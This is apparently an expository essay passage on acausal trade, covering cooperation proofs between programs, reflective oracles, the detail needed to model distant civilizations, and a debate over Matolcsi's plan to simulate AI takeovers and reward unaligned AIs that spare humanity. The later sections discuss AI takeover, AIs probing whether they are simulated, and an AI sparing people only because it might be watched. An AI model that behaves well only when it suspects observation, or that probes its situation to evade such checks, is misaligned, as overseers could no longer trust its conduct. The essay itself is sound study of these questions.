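5. □(□*x* → *x*). Line 4 is now proved, so the group is provably trustworthy.
6. *x*. Lines 3 and 5 imply that the group cooperates.

The usual proof of Löb's theorem constructs an extra self-referring sentence, but here the members' rule already contains the self-reference. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* claims that the resulting proofs of group cooperation are about three times as efficient in length and complexity. The lemma covers groups of any size, and the number of simulations doesn't increase as the group grows.

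Critch applied these ideas to acausal trade in *acausal normalcy*. He argues that two agents can each write a self-validating argument about the other, and that this takes far less computation than nested simulations. But proofs can be hard to find when the opponent is something like a large neural network, so Cooper and colleagues turned to simulation.

### Reflective oracles

Both approaches so far use a trick to stop the regress. Another question is whether agents can have accurate beliefs about each other at all without contradiction. A perfect predictor available to every program seems impossible, because a program could use it to predict its own action and then do the opposite.

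*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction by letting the predictor answer some questions at random. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "is this program more than 50% likely to cooperate?" about programs that can themselves consult it. The answer has to be right if the probability is above or below 50%, but can be random if the probability is exactly 50%. Suppose a program asks this about itself and does the opposite of what it hears. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program cooperates half the time, so the probability is exactly 50% and the random answer is allowed.

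This guarantees that agents who reason about each other can have consistent beliefs, but not that they will cooperate. The agents that Fallenstein and colleagues define use causal decision theory, so they defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Even two programs that each cooperate as often as the other does could settle at any rate of cooperation from 0% to 100%.

*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* discusses a program called NicerBot, which is designed to raise this rate by cooperating with a probability ε higher than its opponent's predicted probability of cooperating. Two NicerBots eventually cooperate fully, but NicerBot isn't the best response to itself. At ε = 0.1, an opponent can defect 10% of the time while NicerBot still always cooperates, which gives the opponent 2.1 on average instead of 2. The ε-grounded program avoids this problem. If its opponent defects 10% of the time, it cooperates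 only 91% of the time, and the opponent gets 1.92.

No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can keep revising its answers until each one eventually settles, though it may be impossible to tell when an answer has settled. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) considers them a distantly plausible model of real reasoning, but finds it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. This matters because different oracles can give different answers about the same situation. If two programs each try to match the other's move, one oracle could predict that both cooperate and another that both defect, and each prediction would be consistent. Players who met repeatedly could at least learn from each other's past moves, but distant civilizations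 never see each other's moves.

### When the partner's program is a guess

All of these methods except the joint simulation device let each program read or run the other's code. Oesterheld expects that players usually won't see all of each other's code, even when they are AI systems on Earth. A distant civilization sees none of its partner's code and can only assign probabilities to the programs its partner might be running.

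Distant civilizations have a different reason to cooperate than agents in a program game do. In a program game, if B submits a different program, A's program reads the new one and responds to it. If B is a distant civilization that changes its plans, A still has the same guess about B. A causal decision theorist in B's place would therefore defect. Kovarik and colleagues say an advantage of their setup is that cooperation doesn't depend on a controversial decision theory, because the other agent actually observes the simulated defection. Cooperation between distant civilizations lacks this advantage, because only an evidential or logical link connects B's choice to what A's model of B does.

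How accurate would the model have to be? Suppose that A and B are the only two civilizations, and that A applies the ε-grounded rule to its model of B, with ε = 0.1. The model matches B's real choice with probability *c*, whichever choice B makes. If B cooperates instead of defecting, A becomes 0.9 × (2*c* − 1) more likely to cooperate. A's cooperation is worth 2 to B, and cooperating costs B 1, so B gains on average if

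2 × 0.9 × (2*c* − 1) > 1,

which holds when *c* is above about 0.78. This is only slightly stricter than the threshold of 0.75 for imperfect copies in the same game. If B also thinks there is only a probability *q* that A applies such a rule at all, the left side shrinks in proportion to *q*. Below a *q* of about 0.56, even a perfect model wouldn't be good enough.

Much less accurate models are enough if the trade is more lucrative. If A and B could each give up 1 unit to provide the other with 100, A's model would need to be right only about 53% of the time, even at *q* = 0.2. An evidential reasoner therefore does not need readable code, provided the gains are large and its model does better than chance.

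A must also stick to its rule after simulating B, even though an evidential reasoner that knows its partner's choice no longer has a reason to cooperate. The programs in a program game can't abandon their rules because, as Oesterheld observes, they follow their code rather than maximize expected utility. A civilization would have to commit to copying the simulated move, or be updateless, before it saw the result.

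Nested guesses raise a further difficulty. B can't read A's code either, so A's model of B has to include B's guess about A, which includes a guess about B, and so on. Suppose everyone believes that any given civilization follows the ε-grounded rule with probability *q* and otherwise always defects. At each level, the civilization picks a possible partner at random according to these beliefs and simulates it. The chain ends in cooperation only if some copy cooperates at random before the chain reaches a defector. The probability *x* that a civilization following the rule cooperates must then satisfy *x* = ε + (1 − ε)*qx*, which gives

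*x* = ε / (1 − (1 − ε)*q*).

| Probability *q* that a partner follows the rule | Cooperation at ε = 0.01 | Cooperation at ε = 0.1 | Cooperation at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 53% | 91% |

When agents can read each other's code, a small ε gives the best protection against exploitation but makes the computation longer. When they can only guess, a small ε also makes cooperation fragile, because a longer chain has more chances to reach a defector. At ε = 0.01, a 1% doubt about each partner halves the rate of cooperation. Raising ε shortens the chain, but the agent then cooperates more often regardless of what its partner does.

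A civilization could avoid this decay by using a threshold instead of copying a single simulated partner. It might cooperate whenever it expects at least 80% of its possible partners to cooperate. If 90% of civilizations follow this rule and the rest defect, the followers can all cooperate consistently with the rule. But they can also all defect consistently with it, if they expect everyone else to defect. The civilizations would need some further reason to expect cooperation.

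Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma provide such a reason for programs that can prove things about each other. Part of their reasoning also applies to civilizations that can't read each other's code. A civilization could prove that agents of a certain kind cooperate whenever they can verify that they are all of that kind. It can't verify this about a distant partner, but it can estimate the probability *q* that the partner is of that kind. If it decides to act as it would in a verified group, it has to account for its doubt about the partner only once, instead of at every level. In the prisoner's dilemma here, suppose that agents of this kind all make the same decision about whether to cooperate without verification, and that everyone else defects. Cooperating is then worth 2*q* and defecting is worth 1, so an evidential reasoner cooperates if *q* is above 0.5.

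This is a bet that the other agents reason alike, and no theorem supports it. Filan takes the proof-based results as a model of agents who have good beliefs about each other, and hopes that something like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs. But *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes that Löb's theorem is known to fail in theories where agents assign probabilities to statements about their own reasoning. Payor's lemma needs fewer logical rules, so it may be easier to adapt. The post discusses a probabilistic version, though its author now stands by only "some of the core intuitions". *Payor's Lemma*, a reference page last edited in May 2026, still says the lemma might make cooperation under uncertainty possible if a probabilistic version works.

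## Choosing how detailed a model has to be

A short proof about a partner takes far less computation than a simulation of the partner, but also reveals less. A civilization that wants to trade has to find out what its partners value, whether they cooperate, and on what terms. A model that can be used to answer one of these questions may be useless for the others.

### From an argument to a whole history

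Suppose a civilization of suffering reducers hopes to trade with art lovers. It could use any of the models below, listed from least to most detailed.

| Model | Example | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| General argument about all civilizations | Anything that makes plans needs secure resources | Values that nearly everyone shares | What art lovers want that others don't |
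| Statistical model of types | A quarter of civilizations care mostly about art, and half of those cooperate | What partners value, how common they are and, given a bargaining rule, how much to offer | Whether their cooperation depends on the modeler's |
| Model of one decision procedure | The rule "cooperate if at least 80% of possible partners would" | Whether followers of the rule cooperate, and under what conditions | What the followers value and how many there are |
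| Simulation of individual deciders | A simulated council of art lovers considers a deal | Whether these deciders accept particular terms | Whether they are typical |
| Simulation of a whole history | A run from the first tribes to a civilization that spans galaxies | The values, institutions and decisions of one civilization | How common such a civilization is |

*Acausal trade* suggests that a coarse model can suffice. It can be enough to know that a partner is a powerful optimizer, has a certain utility function and can use resources. Similarly, a weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict that she will win. One can tell from such a model what the partner would welcome, but to conclude that the partner will cooperate, one must also assume that both sides reason alike.

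A more detailed model isn't always more informative. A simulated history is a single sample, so it provides little evidence of how common its outcome is. If a quarter of all histories lead to art lovers, a civilization that simulates 100 of them will typically misjudge that share by about 4 percentage points. It could instead build a statistical model and simulate a few histories to test it. Simulating fewer histories would also limit how many minds it might create, since the two most detailed kinds of model could contain minds.

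### Whether reasoning can replace simulation

Critch argues against simulation mainly because of the computing resources it requires. When civilizations A and B simulate each other, the simulations have to fit inside one another, and the computer running them can run out of memory. An argument can refer to the other side's argument without containing it, as the six-line proof of Payor's lemma does. That proof is the same length whether the partner is a small program or a civilization of a trillion people.

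But the proof assumes that the partner follows a certain rule, and the modeler needs other evidence for that. The proof also doesn't show what the partner wants. Critch would avoid this second problem by reasoning about norms that nearly everyone accepts, which works only to the extent that such norms exist and leave something to trade.

The argument that simulation takes too much computation is also weaker against simulations that aren't nested. In the 2025 LessWrong thread *help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work*, one participant proposed simulating the histories of other civilizations only until their values lock in, which he expected to happen soon after they develop superintelligent AI. A simulation that stops before its inhabitants start modeling anyone else contains no nested simulations. The modeler could use it to learn what they want, then work out the terms of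 a trade by reasoning.

Another participant objected that there are too many possible agents to model even briefly. He claimed that they outnumber the atom-femtoseconds in the universe, where an atom-femtosecond is one atom existing for a millionth of a billionth of a second. The observable universe has had roughly 10¹¹³ of these so far. There are more than 10¹²⁰ different strings of 400 bits, enough for a fifty-character sentence, and a description of an agent's goals could be much longer. He concluded that a civilization could at best model an average over very broad classes of agents, whose goals would vary so much that trade would achieve almost nothing. He thought trade had a chance only if intelligent agents have between ten and 10³⁰ plausible sets of preferences, which he considered an extraordinarily specific condition.

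A third participant replied that a modeler can narrow the search by ignoring agents that would never consider it in return or whose wishes require very different physics. It can also look for partners that are easy to satisfy. For example, an agent might ideally want a precise arrangement of molecules that no one could guess, but it might settle for a large number of granite spheres.

A few kinds of agents could make up most of the civilizations that exist, even though many more kinds are possible. If they don't, detailed models are even less workable than coarse ones, because no civilization could simulate more than a negligible fraction of its possible partners.

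Ngo's *A sketch of acausal trade in practice* assumes that values cluster. If civilizations differ mainly in how much they value individual freedom and knowledge, each can simply give some weight to both. Ngo thinks more detailed models are feasible mainly for closely related civilizations, like the Confucian one in his example. With detailed enough models, civilizations might even create an artwork whose parts lie in different universes, but he doubts this would matter much because tastes probably vary so widely.

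A commenter on Ngo's post added that people already cooperate by using rough heuristics to predict one another, without proofs or exact simulations. However, people can correct their heuristics when someone surprises them. A modeler can't do this with a distant partner because it never observes what the partner does.

### Processes with no shortcut

A civilization might have to simulate its partners anyway if there is no quicker way to find out how they develop. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can get its result faster than by going through its steps. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) gives an example of a reducible process, in which a bacterial colony starts with one bacterium and doubles every generation. A program that adds the new bacteria one at a time needs 1,048,575 additions to cover 20 generations. A program that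 doubles the total needs 20 steps, and one that calculates 2²⁰ by repeated squaring needs fewer still. If the development of civilizations allows no such shortcuts, psychohistory can't predict it in full detail without reproducing it.

Wolfram developed the idea by studying cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next color depends on its current color and its two neighbors' colors. One of the 256 possible rules, rule 110, can carry out any computation if it starts from the right row of cells.

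Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to predict these automata in less detail. They grouped neighboring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value and looked for a new rule that would predict the blocks exactly. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 automata.

Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and called a block black only if all three cells were black. These blocks follow rule 128, under which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbors were black. A stretch of nine black blocks therefore loses one at each end per step and disappears after five steps of rule 128, or 15 steps of rule 146. Anyone can work this out without running rule 146, though the coarse rule doesn't describe patterns smaller than a block.

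The result is weaker than the figure of 240 suggests, because the new rule can be as complicated as the old one. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible, and the only simple description they found for it is trivial. If white is 0 and black is 1, the pattern 01010 can appear in the first row but never again. A model that tracks only this pattern makes perfect predictions but is useless for almost anything else. Israeli and Goldenfeld don't know whether they failed on the remaining 16 rules because they lacked computing power or for some deeper reason.

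Each cubic meter of air in an office contains more than 10²⁵ molecules, and *Prediction* (2010) notes that each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Yet a simple formula relates the air's temperature to its pressure. Wolfram himself accepts that simple rules often allow shortcuts. In a passage that MathWorld quotes, he points out that under rule 30, which produces a complicated triangular pattern, a short calculation shows which cells lie outside the triangle and must therefore be white.

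Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility rules out prediction only if the prediction must cover every case, extend infinitely far ahead or be perfectly precise. He compares prediction to finding the shortest route through 100 towns. By one estimate he cites, a computer that used every atom in the universe as a processor would need 10⁶² centuries to find the exact answer, but fast methods find good routes. Scientific predictions never meet such strict standards, and a trading partner's predictions don't need to either.

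How detailed a model has to be depends on what the modeler wants to know. If many different histories lead to a few kinds of values, a coarse model can predict those values. Predicting whether a particular partner cooperates is harder, even though the answer is only yes or no. Suppose a council of art lovers votes on a deal. A rough model can predict which side wins if the vote is 90 to 10, but if it is 51 to 49, the modeler may have to simulate every member. Similarly, in a row of black and white cells, changing the color of any one cell changes whether the number of black cells is odd.

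A civilization with many partners can often avoid this problem. It only needs to know what share of such councils accept, and that share may be steady even if each close vote is unpredictable, just as about half of a million coin tosses come up heads. The exact terms are harder to predict, because a partner with very particular tastes may care about details that a coarse model leaves out.

### Civilizations that simulate each other completely

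The blogger Scott Alexander described the most detailed kind of modeling in a speculative 2018 post. According to Heinen's *Universes Out of Sync* (2022), Alexander imagines superintelligent AIs in separate universes that simulate one another's universes and predict every move. The AIs hold the same negotiations in parallel, and each then replaces its values with a compromise, such as an average of everyone's values. Heinen argues that trade is impossible in this scenario, whether or not the simulations are perfect.

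His argument against perfect simulations runs as follows.

1. A perfect simulation of a universe is qualitatively identical to a real universe.
2. Real universes can't communicate with each other.
3. An AI therefore can't communicate with its perfect simulation.
4. To trade, it would have to observe the simulation.
5. It therefore can't trade by using perfect simulations.

The third step doesn't follow. The AI has no contact with the distant universe, but the simulation runs on a computer in the AI's own universe. Similarly, if someone correctly guesses the text of a sealed letter and writes it down, anyone can read the copy without opening the letter.

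Heinen also points out that what an AI sees in its simulation would change its course. Its partner would have to predict that change too, which leads back to the regress of mutual modeling. A simulation that stops at random, or a proof, can end the regress, but neither is a complete simulation.

Memory is also a problem if both AIs simulate each other's universes completely. If A stores every detail of B's universe, including B's complete record of A's universe, then A's memory must hold a full copy of itself plus everything else in B's universe. No finite memory can hold this much unless the AIs can compress the records a great deal. Heinen's conclusion is therefore probably right for perfect simulations of this kind, though for a different reason.

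His argument against imperfect simulations applies much more widely. He writes that even a slight error makes a simulation diverge from the universe it represents, and that the AI can't detect the growing divergence because it can't observe the original. This doesn't by itself prevent a trade, which requires only that the model predict the partner's choice well enough.

Suppose that A copies the choice its model predicts for B, without the random cooperation of the ε-grounded program, and that B loses 1 unit by helping. If the model's accuracy is *c*, the probability that A helps is higher by 2*c* − 1 if B helps than if B doesn't. The table shows what an evidential reasoner in B's place expects to gain by helping, for two possible values of A's help to B.

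| Accuracy of A's model | A's help is worth 2 | A's help is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 99 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 79 |
| 75% | 0 | 49 |
| 60% | −0.6 | 19 |
| 50% | −1 | −1 |

Errors reduce the gain steadily, but the trade fails only when accuracy falls to a threshold. That threshold is 75% if A's help is worth 2 and 50.5% if it is worth 100.

The drift that Heinen describes could still bring accuracy down to the threshold. Suppose a simulation starts out perfect and 2*c* − 1 halves every thousand simulated years. The smaller trade then stops being worthwhile after 1,000 years and the larger one after about 6,600. Someone who wanted to trade with one particular universe by simulating its whole history would have good reason to worry about this drift.

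In a large world, however, a modeler rarely needs to follow a particular universe. If errors turn a simulated civilization of art lovers into a slightly different one, that second civilization probably exists somewhere too. Random errors largely cancel out over many runs, but systematic errors remain, such as making every society a little too peaceful. Heinen's point that nobody can check the simulation against the original matters most for systematic errors, because repeating a biased simulation only makes the modeler more confident in the wrong answer.

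Heinen also objects that an AI that simulates a more complex one will fall behind, so the AIs would need a limit on how complex any of them may become. They could agree on this limit only through acausal trade, which already requires it. But falling behind matters only if the two must act at the same time, and civilizations without contact never have to wait for each other's moves. An AI that lacks the resources to finish a full simulation can use a coarser model. *Acausal trade* mentions a different limit, that the weaker side must be able to do something worthwhile for the stronger. This excludes some partners, but nobody has to agree on it in advance.

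The compromise Alexander describes doesn't require complete simulations either. To average everyone's values, an AI needs to know which values exist and how common each is, and a statistical model can estimate both.

Finally, Heinen doubts the assumption behind the Level IV multiverse that everything, including consciousness, is ultimately mathematical. If he is right, partners that would exist only as mathematical structures may not exist at all, but civilizations in distant parts of ordinary space would remain possible partners.

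### When to stop adding detail

Finnveden's rule for evidence about correlations also works for models. Agents should gather evidence if doing so takes few enough resources and the evidence could change their minds about whether a deal is worthwhile. Suppose a deal will either gain a civilization 4 units or lose it 1, with equal probability. Without a better model, the civilization accepts and expects to gain 1.5. If it could use a better model to find out which outcome to expect, it would accept only the good deal and expect 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the model is worth up to 0.5. If the worse outcome were a gain of 1, the civilization would accept either way and the model would be worth nothing.

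When a civilization can adjust how much it gives, almost any new information changes the amount slightly, so the size of the resulting improvement matters. In Treutlein's square-root example, two types that each make up 25% of the other's possible partners gain 5.4% if both know this. If both wrongly believe the figure is 30%, they give too much but still gain about 5.0%. Correcting the error would add less than 0.4% of what each would have produced without a deal. Doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. A rough estimate therefore captures most of the gain, and each further refinement adds less than the one before.

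Extra detail can do harm if it increases confidence more than accuracy. Tabatabaei Ghomi compares two weather forecasters who are each right on 60% of days, using the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The forecaster who claims 60% confidence scores 0.48, and the one who claims 90% scores 0.66, worse than the 0.5 she would get by always giving even odds. A vivid simulation of a partner could easily make a civilization overconfident in the same way if the civilization can't check the simulation.

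The rule needs one adjustment, because partners may behave differently if they expect the modeler to check. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to run a perfectly accurate simulation of the other. It finds that the information gained is often worth exactly the payoff given up. A simple game shows why. Player A can walk away, which leaves both players with 0, or trust player B. If B honors that trust, each gets 1. If B cheats, A loses 1 and B gets 2. Without simulation, B would cheat, so A walks away.

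Now suppose A can simulate B first, which lowers A's payoff by 0.1, and then trusts B only if the simulation shows that B will honor the trust. In one equilibrium, A simulates half the time and trusts blindly otherwise, while B honors the trust 90% of the time. Each simulation prevents an average loss of 0.1, which offsets the 0.1 A gives up to run it, so A does equally well with or without simulating. A gets 0.8 on average and B gets 1. If A never simulated, both would get nothing, because B would always cheat and A would therefore not trust B.

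*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* also finds cases where simulation makes both players worse off. A modeler should therefore evaluate its whole policy for checking partners, including how they would respond if they predicted that policy. It should add detail only while the detail could change what it does, or what its partners do because they expect to be checked, by enough to justify the extra resources.

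## A worked case of paying hypothetical AIs to spare their makers

The most concrete proposal for acausal trade in the literature is a deal between humans who succeed in aligning a superintelligence and AIs that take over in worlds where humans fail. Rolf Nelson suggested an early version on the SL4 message board in 2007, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* later touched on the idea, calling it "anthropic capture". *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi 2024) developed it into a plan that specifies how much humans would give the AIs in return for sparing their makers.

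Under the plan, a civilization that has aligned its AI and settled much of the universe uses a small fraction of its resources to simulate many societies that are about to build AI. Whenever an unaligned AI takes over in a simulation, the civilization watches it. The AI passes if it stops anyone from building a dangerous rival, otherwise leaves its makers alone, and rewrites itself so that it will let them live freely on their planet for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is simulated. If the AI passes, the civilization reveals itself and gives it ten real planets. If the AI harms its makers, or investigates the simulation first, the civilization stops it and gives it at most a server to run on.

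The aim is to influence AIs that have taken over in reality. Such an AI can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to spare its makers.

The winners must work out what the AIs want, and each AI must work out who might be simulating it and what they would reward. Matolcsi thinks the AI's task is manageable, because an AI learns in training to predict what humans will reward. To make it easier, he lists what he would offer. He would give an AI ten planets for leaving humanity alone, less in proportion to how many people it killed while taking over, and two planets if it let at least some humans live on in freedom. He would give ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants don't really mind.

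### The AI's calculation

Suppose an AI wants only paperclips and values every planet equally. Let *s* be the probability that it is in one of the simulations. If it spares its makers, it gains ten planets with probability *s* and gives up one with probability 1 − *s*. It should spare them if

10*s* > 1 − *s*,

which holds when *s* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

In one of Matolcsi's examples, humans align AI in half of all Everett branches, and each winning civilization runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. There are two simulated takeovers for every real one, so *s* is 2/3 and the AI expects to gain about 6.3 planets by sparing its makers. One can also calculate the gain without asking whether the AI is in a simulation. For every losing branch, where the AI gives up one planet, there is one winning branch, where humans give AIs 20. Sparing their makers therefore gains the AIs 19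 planets per pair of branches.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, had already argued against several similar ideas. He pointed out that humans can't get half the universe from an AI by promising its simulated copies less than half, or reward the AI with resources it has just handed over. Matolcsi's plan avoids both problems by having humans ask for one planet and offer ten from branches where they aligned their AI in the ordinary way.

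Matolcsi hoped for more from an AI that only wants to survive. In the simulations, such an AI would certainly survive if it handed power to a successor aligned with humans. It would have a 50% chance if it merely spared them, and at most a 25% chance if it did neither. But other simulators could make demands of the same AI, and commenters expected this competition to force simulators to offer it more. Matolcsi came to agree that this part would probably fail.

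### How much weight the winners have

Soares thinks the winning branches may have far too little weight to pay for anything. Facts that nobody has discovered, such as how hard alignment is, may already almost settle the outcome, so giving humanity a 20% chance of success doesn't mean that 20% of branches succeed.

Suppose success required 75 independent quantum events, each with even odds, to go the right way. The winning branches would have a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 3 in 10²³. An AI that values matter in proportion to its quantity would discount every payment by that factor. If the winners controlled 10²² stars and gave the AI all of them, it would value the payment at about a quarter of a star.

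Matolcsi answers that the count could start 200 years ago instead of now, when the outcome was less settled, because the winners only have to be similar enough to make the same kind of plan. Soares replies that branches that split off recently contain people who care about this particular population, but almost none of those branches survive. Branches that split off long ago survive more often, but their survivors have a huge number of lost populations to save. Matolcsi thinks only the ratio of winning to losing branches matters, since the number of winners grows too.

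He and Ryan Greenblatt, another participant in the discussion, also argued that 75 events was implausible. Suppose one safety researcher's career lowers the risk of takeover by 1 in 10 billion. A single quantum event decades earlier can determine whether someone that useful is born, so one event can shift the odds by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Even one extra week of work in a twenty-year career would shift them by about 1 in 10 trillion. Soares agreed that 75 events would probably be enough starting fifty years ago. For a doomed Earth starting today, he still guessed it would take more, though he hadn't considered the question in detail.

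The argument makes the astronomical figure hard to defend, but the odds could still be one in many billions. That would be too low, because sparing humanity could deprive the AI of much more than one planet. Turning the whole Earth into a factory might be the fastest way to expand into space, and sparing its inhabitants would delay that expansion. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about one in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies permanently out of reach. Allowing for expanding aliens, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one in 100 million.

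The table shows how much the winners would have to give the AI for it to break even, using this higher figure and assuming that winners and AIs control equally large regions.

| Weight of winning branches relative to losing ones | To offset one planet | To offset a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 planet | 1 in 100 million of their resources |
| 1/10 | 10 planets | 1 in 10 million |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 planets | 1 in 100,000 |
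| 1 in a billion | a billion planets | 10 times everything they have |
| 2⁻⁷⁵ | 4 × 10²² planets | 400 trillion times everything they have |

Matolcsi thinks humans could easily raise one part in ten million for such payments. That would cover a year's delay only if the winners have at least a tenth of the losers' weight, or about a five-hundredth of it by Ord's figure. So the plan can work if the odds of success are fairly poor, but not if they are one in a billion.

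The deal also wouldn't prevent violence during the takeover. An AI racing against rivals could lose the whole universe by moving too slowly, and a few planets wouldn't make up for that risk. Matolcsi accepts that such an AI might use weapons of mass destruction.

### Guessing what the AI wants

The winners also don't know which AI took over in the losing branches. Soares imagines that 1% of branches survive, 1% produce paperclips, 1% produce giant gold obelisks, and so on. The winners would have to divide their payments among a vast number of possible goals.

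If the winners run simulations, they can let each simulated society build its own AI, see what it wants and reward it accordingly. But one commenter calculated that they would never have the resources for enough simulations. If it takes 100 bits to specify an AI's goal, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible goals, or about 10³⁰ (the comment gives 10³³). Ten planets for each would be far more than any civilization owns.

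Matolcsi replied that no single civilization has to compensate them all. Each winning branch can choose a goal at random, with probability proportional to how often AIs end up with it. If there are a thousand equally common goals, an AI that wants obelisks takes over in a thousandth of the losing branches, and a thousandth of the winning branches build obelisks for it. With equally many winners and losers, that AI still receives ten planets for each one it gives up, however many goals there are.

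Soares then questioned whether the winners could choose goals in the right proportions. He compared the problem to a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box. One can easily describe a plausible arrangement of its molecules now, but almost no such arrangement would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, the winners might simulate plausible AIs that hardly ever arise in real branches. If their guesses covered 2ᴺ times as many AIs as actually arise, only one payment in 2ᴺ would serve the goals of a real one. Soares guessed that *N* could be more than 50, and quite possibly 1,000.

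Matolcsi answered that a real AI has the same difficulty telling which AIs are real. Suppose there are only two AIs, a simulated one that wants paperclips and a real one that wants corkscrews. Both know that one of them is simulated, and that the simulated one will get ten real planets if it gives up one. Neither knows whether it is the simulated one, so both should give up a planet. The trade works even though nobody modeled the AI that wants corkscrews.

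The two men agreed to bet $100 on a panel of judges' verdict, but Soares conceded while they were still settling the terms. He accepted that the winners' guesses needn't be so far off, since they could wait until aliens in their own region were about to launch an unaligned AI and use that AI as their sample. He also accepted that an AI should take the deal if it could see no systematic difference in values between real and simulated AIs.

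This answer requires a much better simulation than most acausal trades do, because the simulation must both predict the AI's choice and convince the AI inside it. One commenter argued that an ideal reasoner would notice the difference between a real history and nearly any simulated one, and Soares agreed that fooling a superintelligence would probably be hard. Matolcsi relies on fooling the AI while it is young, and on the winners' control over its sensors. If computer simulations weren't good enough, he would use physical planets under a sky of fake stars.

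Soares drew a different conclusion from the case of the nearby aliens. If the winners are going to meet such an AI anyway, they don't need to deceive it. They can use ordinary trade, offering it a star for stored copies of its makers, and an AI that expects such offers has a reason to keep the copies. But Soares warned that whoever buys the copies may have strange plans for them.

### Whether the winners would pay

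Soares also doubts the winners would spend their resources this way. He suspects one big universe is worth more than twice as much as two small ones, partly because people in the same place can enjoy each other's company. Matolcsi concedes that the deal is bad for a total utilitarian, who would lose ten planets to save one, but Matolcsi wants it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed.

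Only a few of the winners would have to agree with him. If the universe were divided equally among everyone alive today, 80 people would own one hundred-millionth of it.

Matolcsi's motivation might not last, however. He imagined that a million years later, with his friends safe, he might no longer see the point of giving up the planets, so he wanted to commit himself in advance. One commenter replied that nobody today can bind their future self, and compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures when he grows up. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honor such a vow if it covered only a hundred-millionth of his money. Another commenter warned that unnecessary commitments are dangerous in acausal trade. In the end, Matolcsi promised only to support the plan if no serious new objection appeared.

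A weak promise lowers what an AI can expect to receive, but the deal may still be worthwhile. If the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the winners will keep their promise, the amount it expects to receive in the example falls from 20 planets to 10, and the AIs still expect to gain 9 planets per pair of branches.

### Whether anyone has to run the simulations

In the thread under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, one critic called the simulations "mostly a distraction". In the critic's view, the plan works only because the winners have resources to offer the AI, and they could just as well predict it without simulating it.

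The number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that maximizes expected paperclips across all branches. If each winner in the earlier example ran one simulation and handed over 20 planets, the AI would think it only 50% likely that it was simulated, but the AIs would still gain 19 planets per pair of branches. Soares gave a more extreme case, in which humans survive in one branch in a billion and run a trillion simulations there. Simulated AIs outnumber real ones by a thousand to one, but everything the winners own is still worth only a billionth of a universe to the AI. Greenblatt pointed out that this could still be enough to trade for one planet, though not for a large share of the universe.

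Matolcsi agreed about AIs of this kind but gave two reasons to keep the simulations. He thinks it is about 50% likely that the winners would need some kind of simulation to learn what the AIs value and which of them would spare their makers. He also doubts that the first AI to take over will be an ideal reasoner and thinks it could well follow something like causal decision theory. If such an AI believes it may be simulated, it has a causal reason to behave well, since good behavior would bring about the reward. It would have no such reason if the winners merely predicted its behavior from another branch.

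But an AI that responds to the chance of being simulated has to consider every possible simulator. One commenter observed that an AI that had won could run its own simulations to reassure its younger self that it was safe to ignore humans. Matolcsi expects humans to outbid it, because many of them would give up far more than a planet to save Earth, while an AI that values all planets equally would not give up several to gain one. He is less sure what happens if the AI can think of many other simulators with different wishes, since it might then ignore them all.

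### Insurance among civilizations

Greenblatt proposed a version that doesn't depend on human winners. In it, three planets each face an independent 50% risk of AI takeover, and their inhabitants would all give up a thousandth of their future resources to avoid being killed. They could agree that any planet that avoids takeover will pay the AIs on the others to spare their makers. If payment works, the inhabitants of a planet die only if all three planets fail, so their chance of survival rises from 50% to 87.5%.

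Greenblatt argues that updateless agents would honor the deal without a contract because each would have wanted the deal before learning whether it was one of the competent ones. They would pay in counterfactual mugging for the same reason.

Soares objected that competent civilizations would think a little harder and discover that they didn't need the insurance. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large tumor who asks healthy strangers to form an insurance pool. They might give him money out of kindness, but they wouldn't call it insurance. Greenblatt replied that the smoker could have joined as a child, before anyone knew who would smoke. Soares doubts that civilizations have to decide without knowing how competent they are, because their ability to evaluate the deal at all is closely tied to their competence.

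They also disagreed about how strongly the failures are correlated. If alignment is simply too hard for civilizations like ours, all three planets fail together and the pool pays nothing. Greenblatt thinks that even in the worst tenth of cases, more than 0.1% of similar civilizations would keep control of their universes. If 0.1% do, each survivor has 999 others to rescue. Spending one hundred-millionth of a universe on each rescue would use about a hundred-thousandth of the survivor's resources, well below the thousandth that the planets in his example would give up. Soares thinks it quite possible that nearly all similar civilizations fail together.

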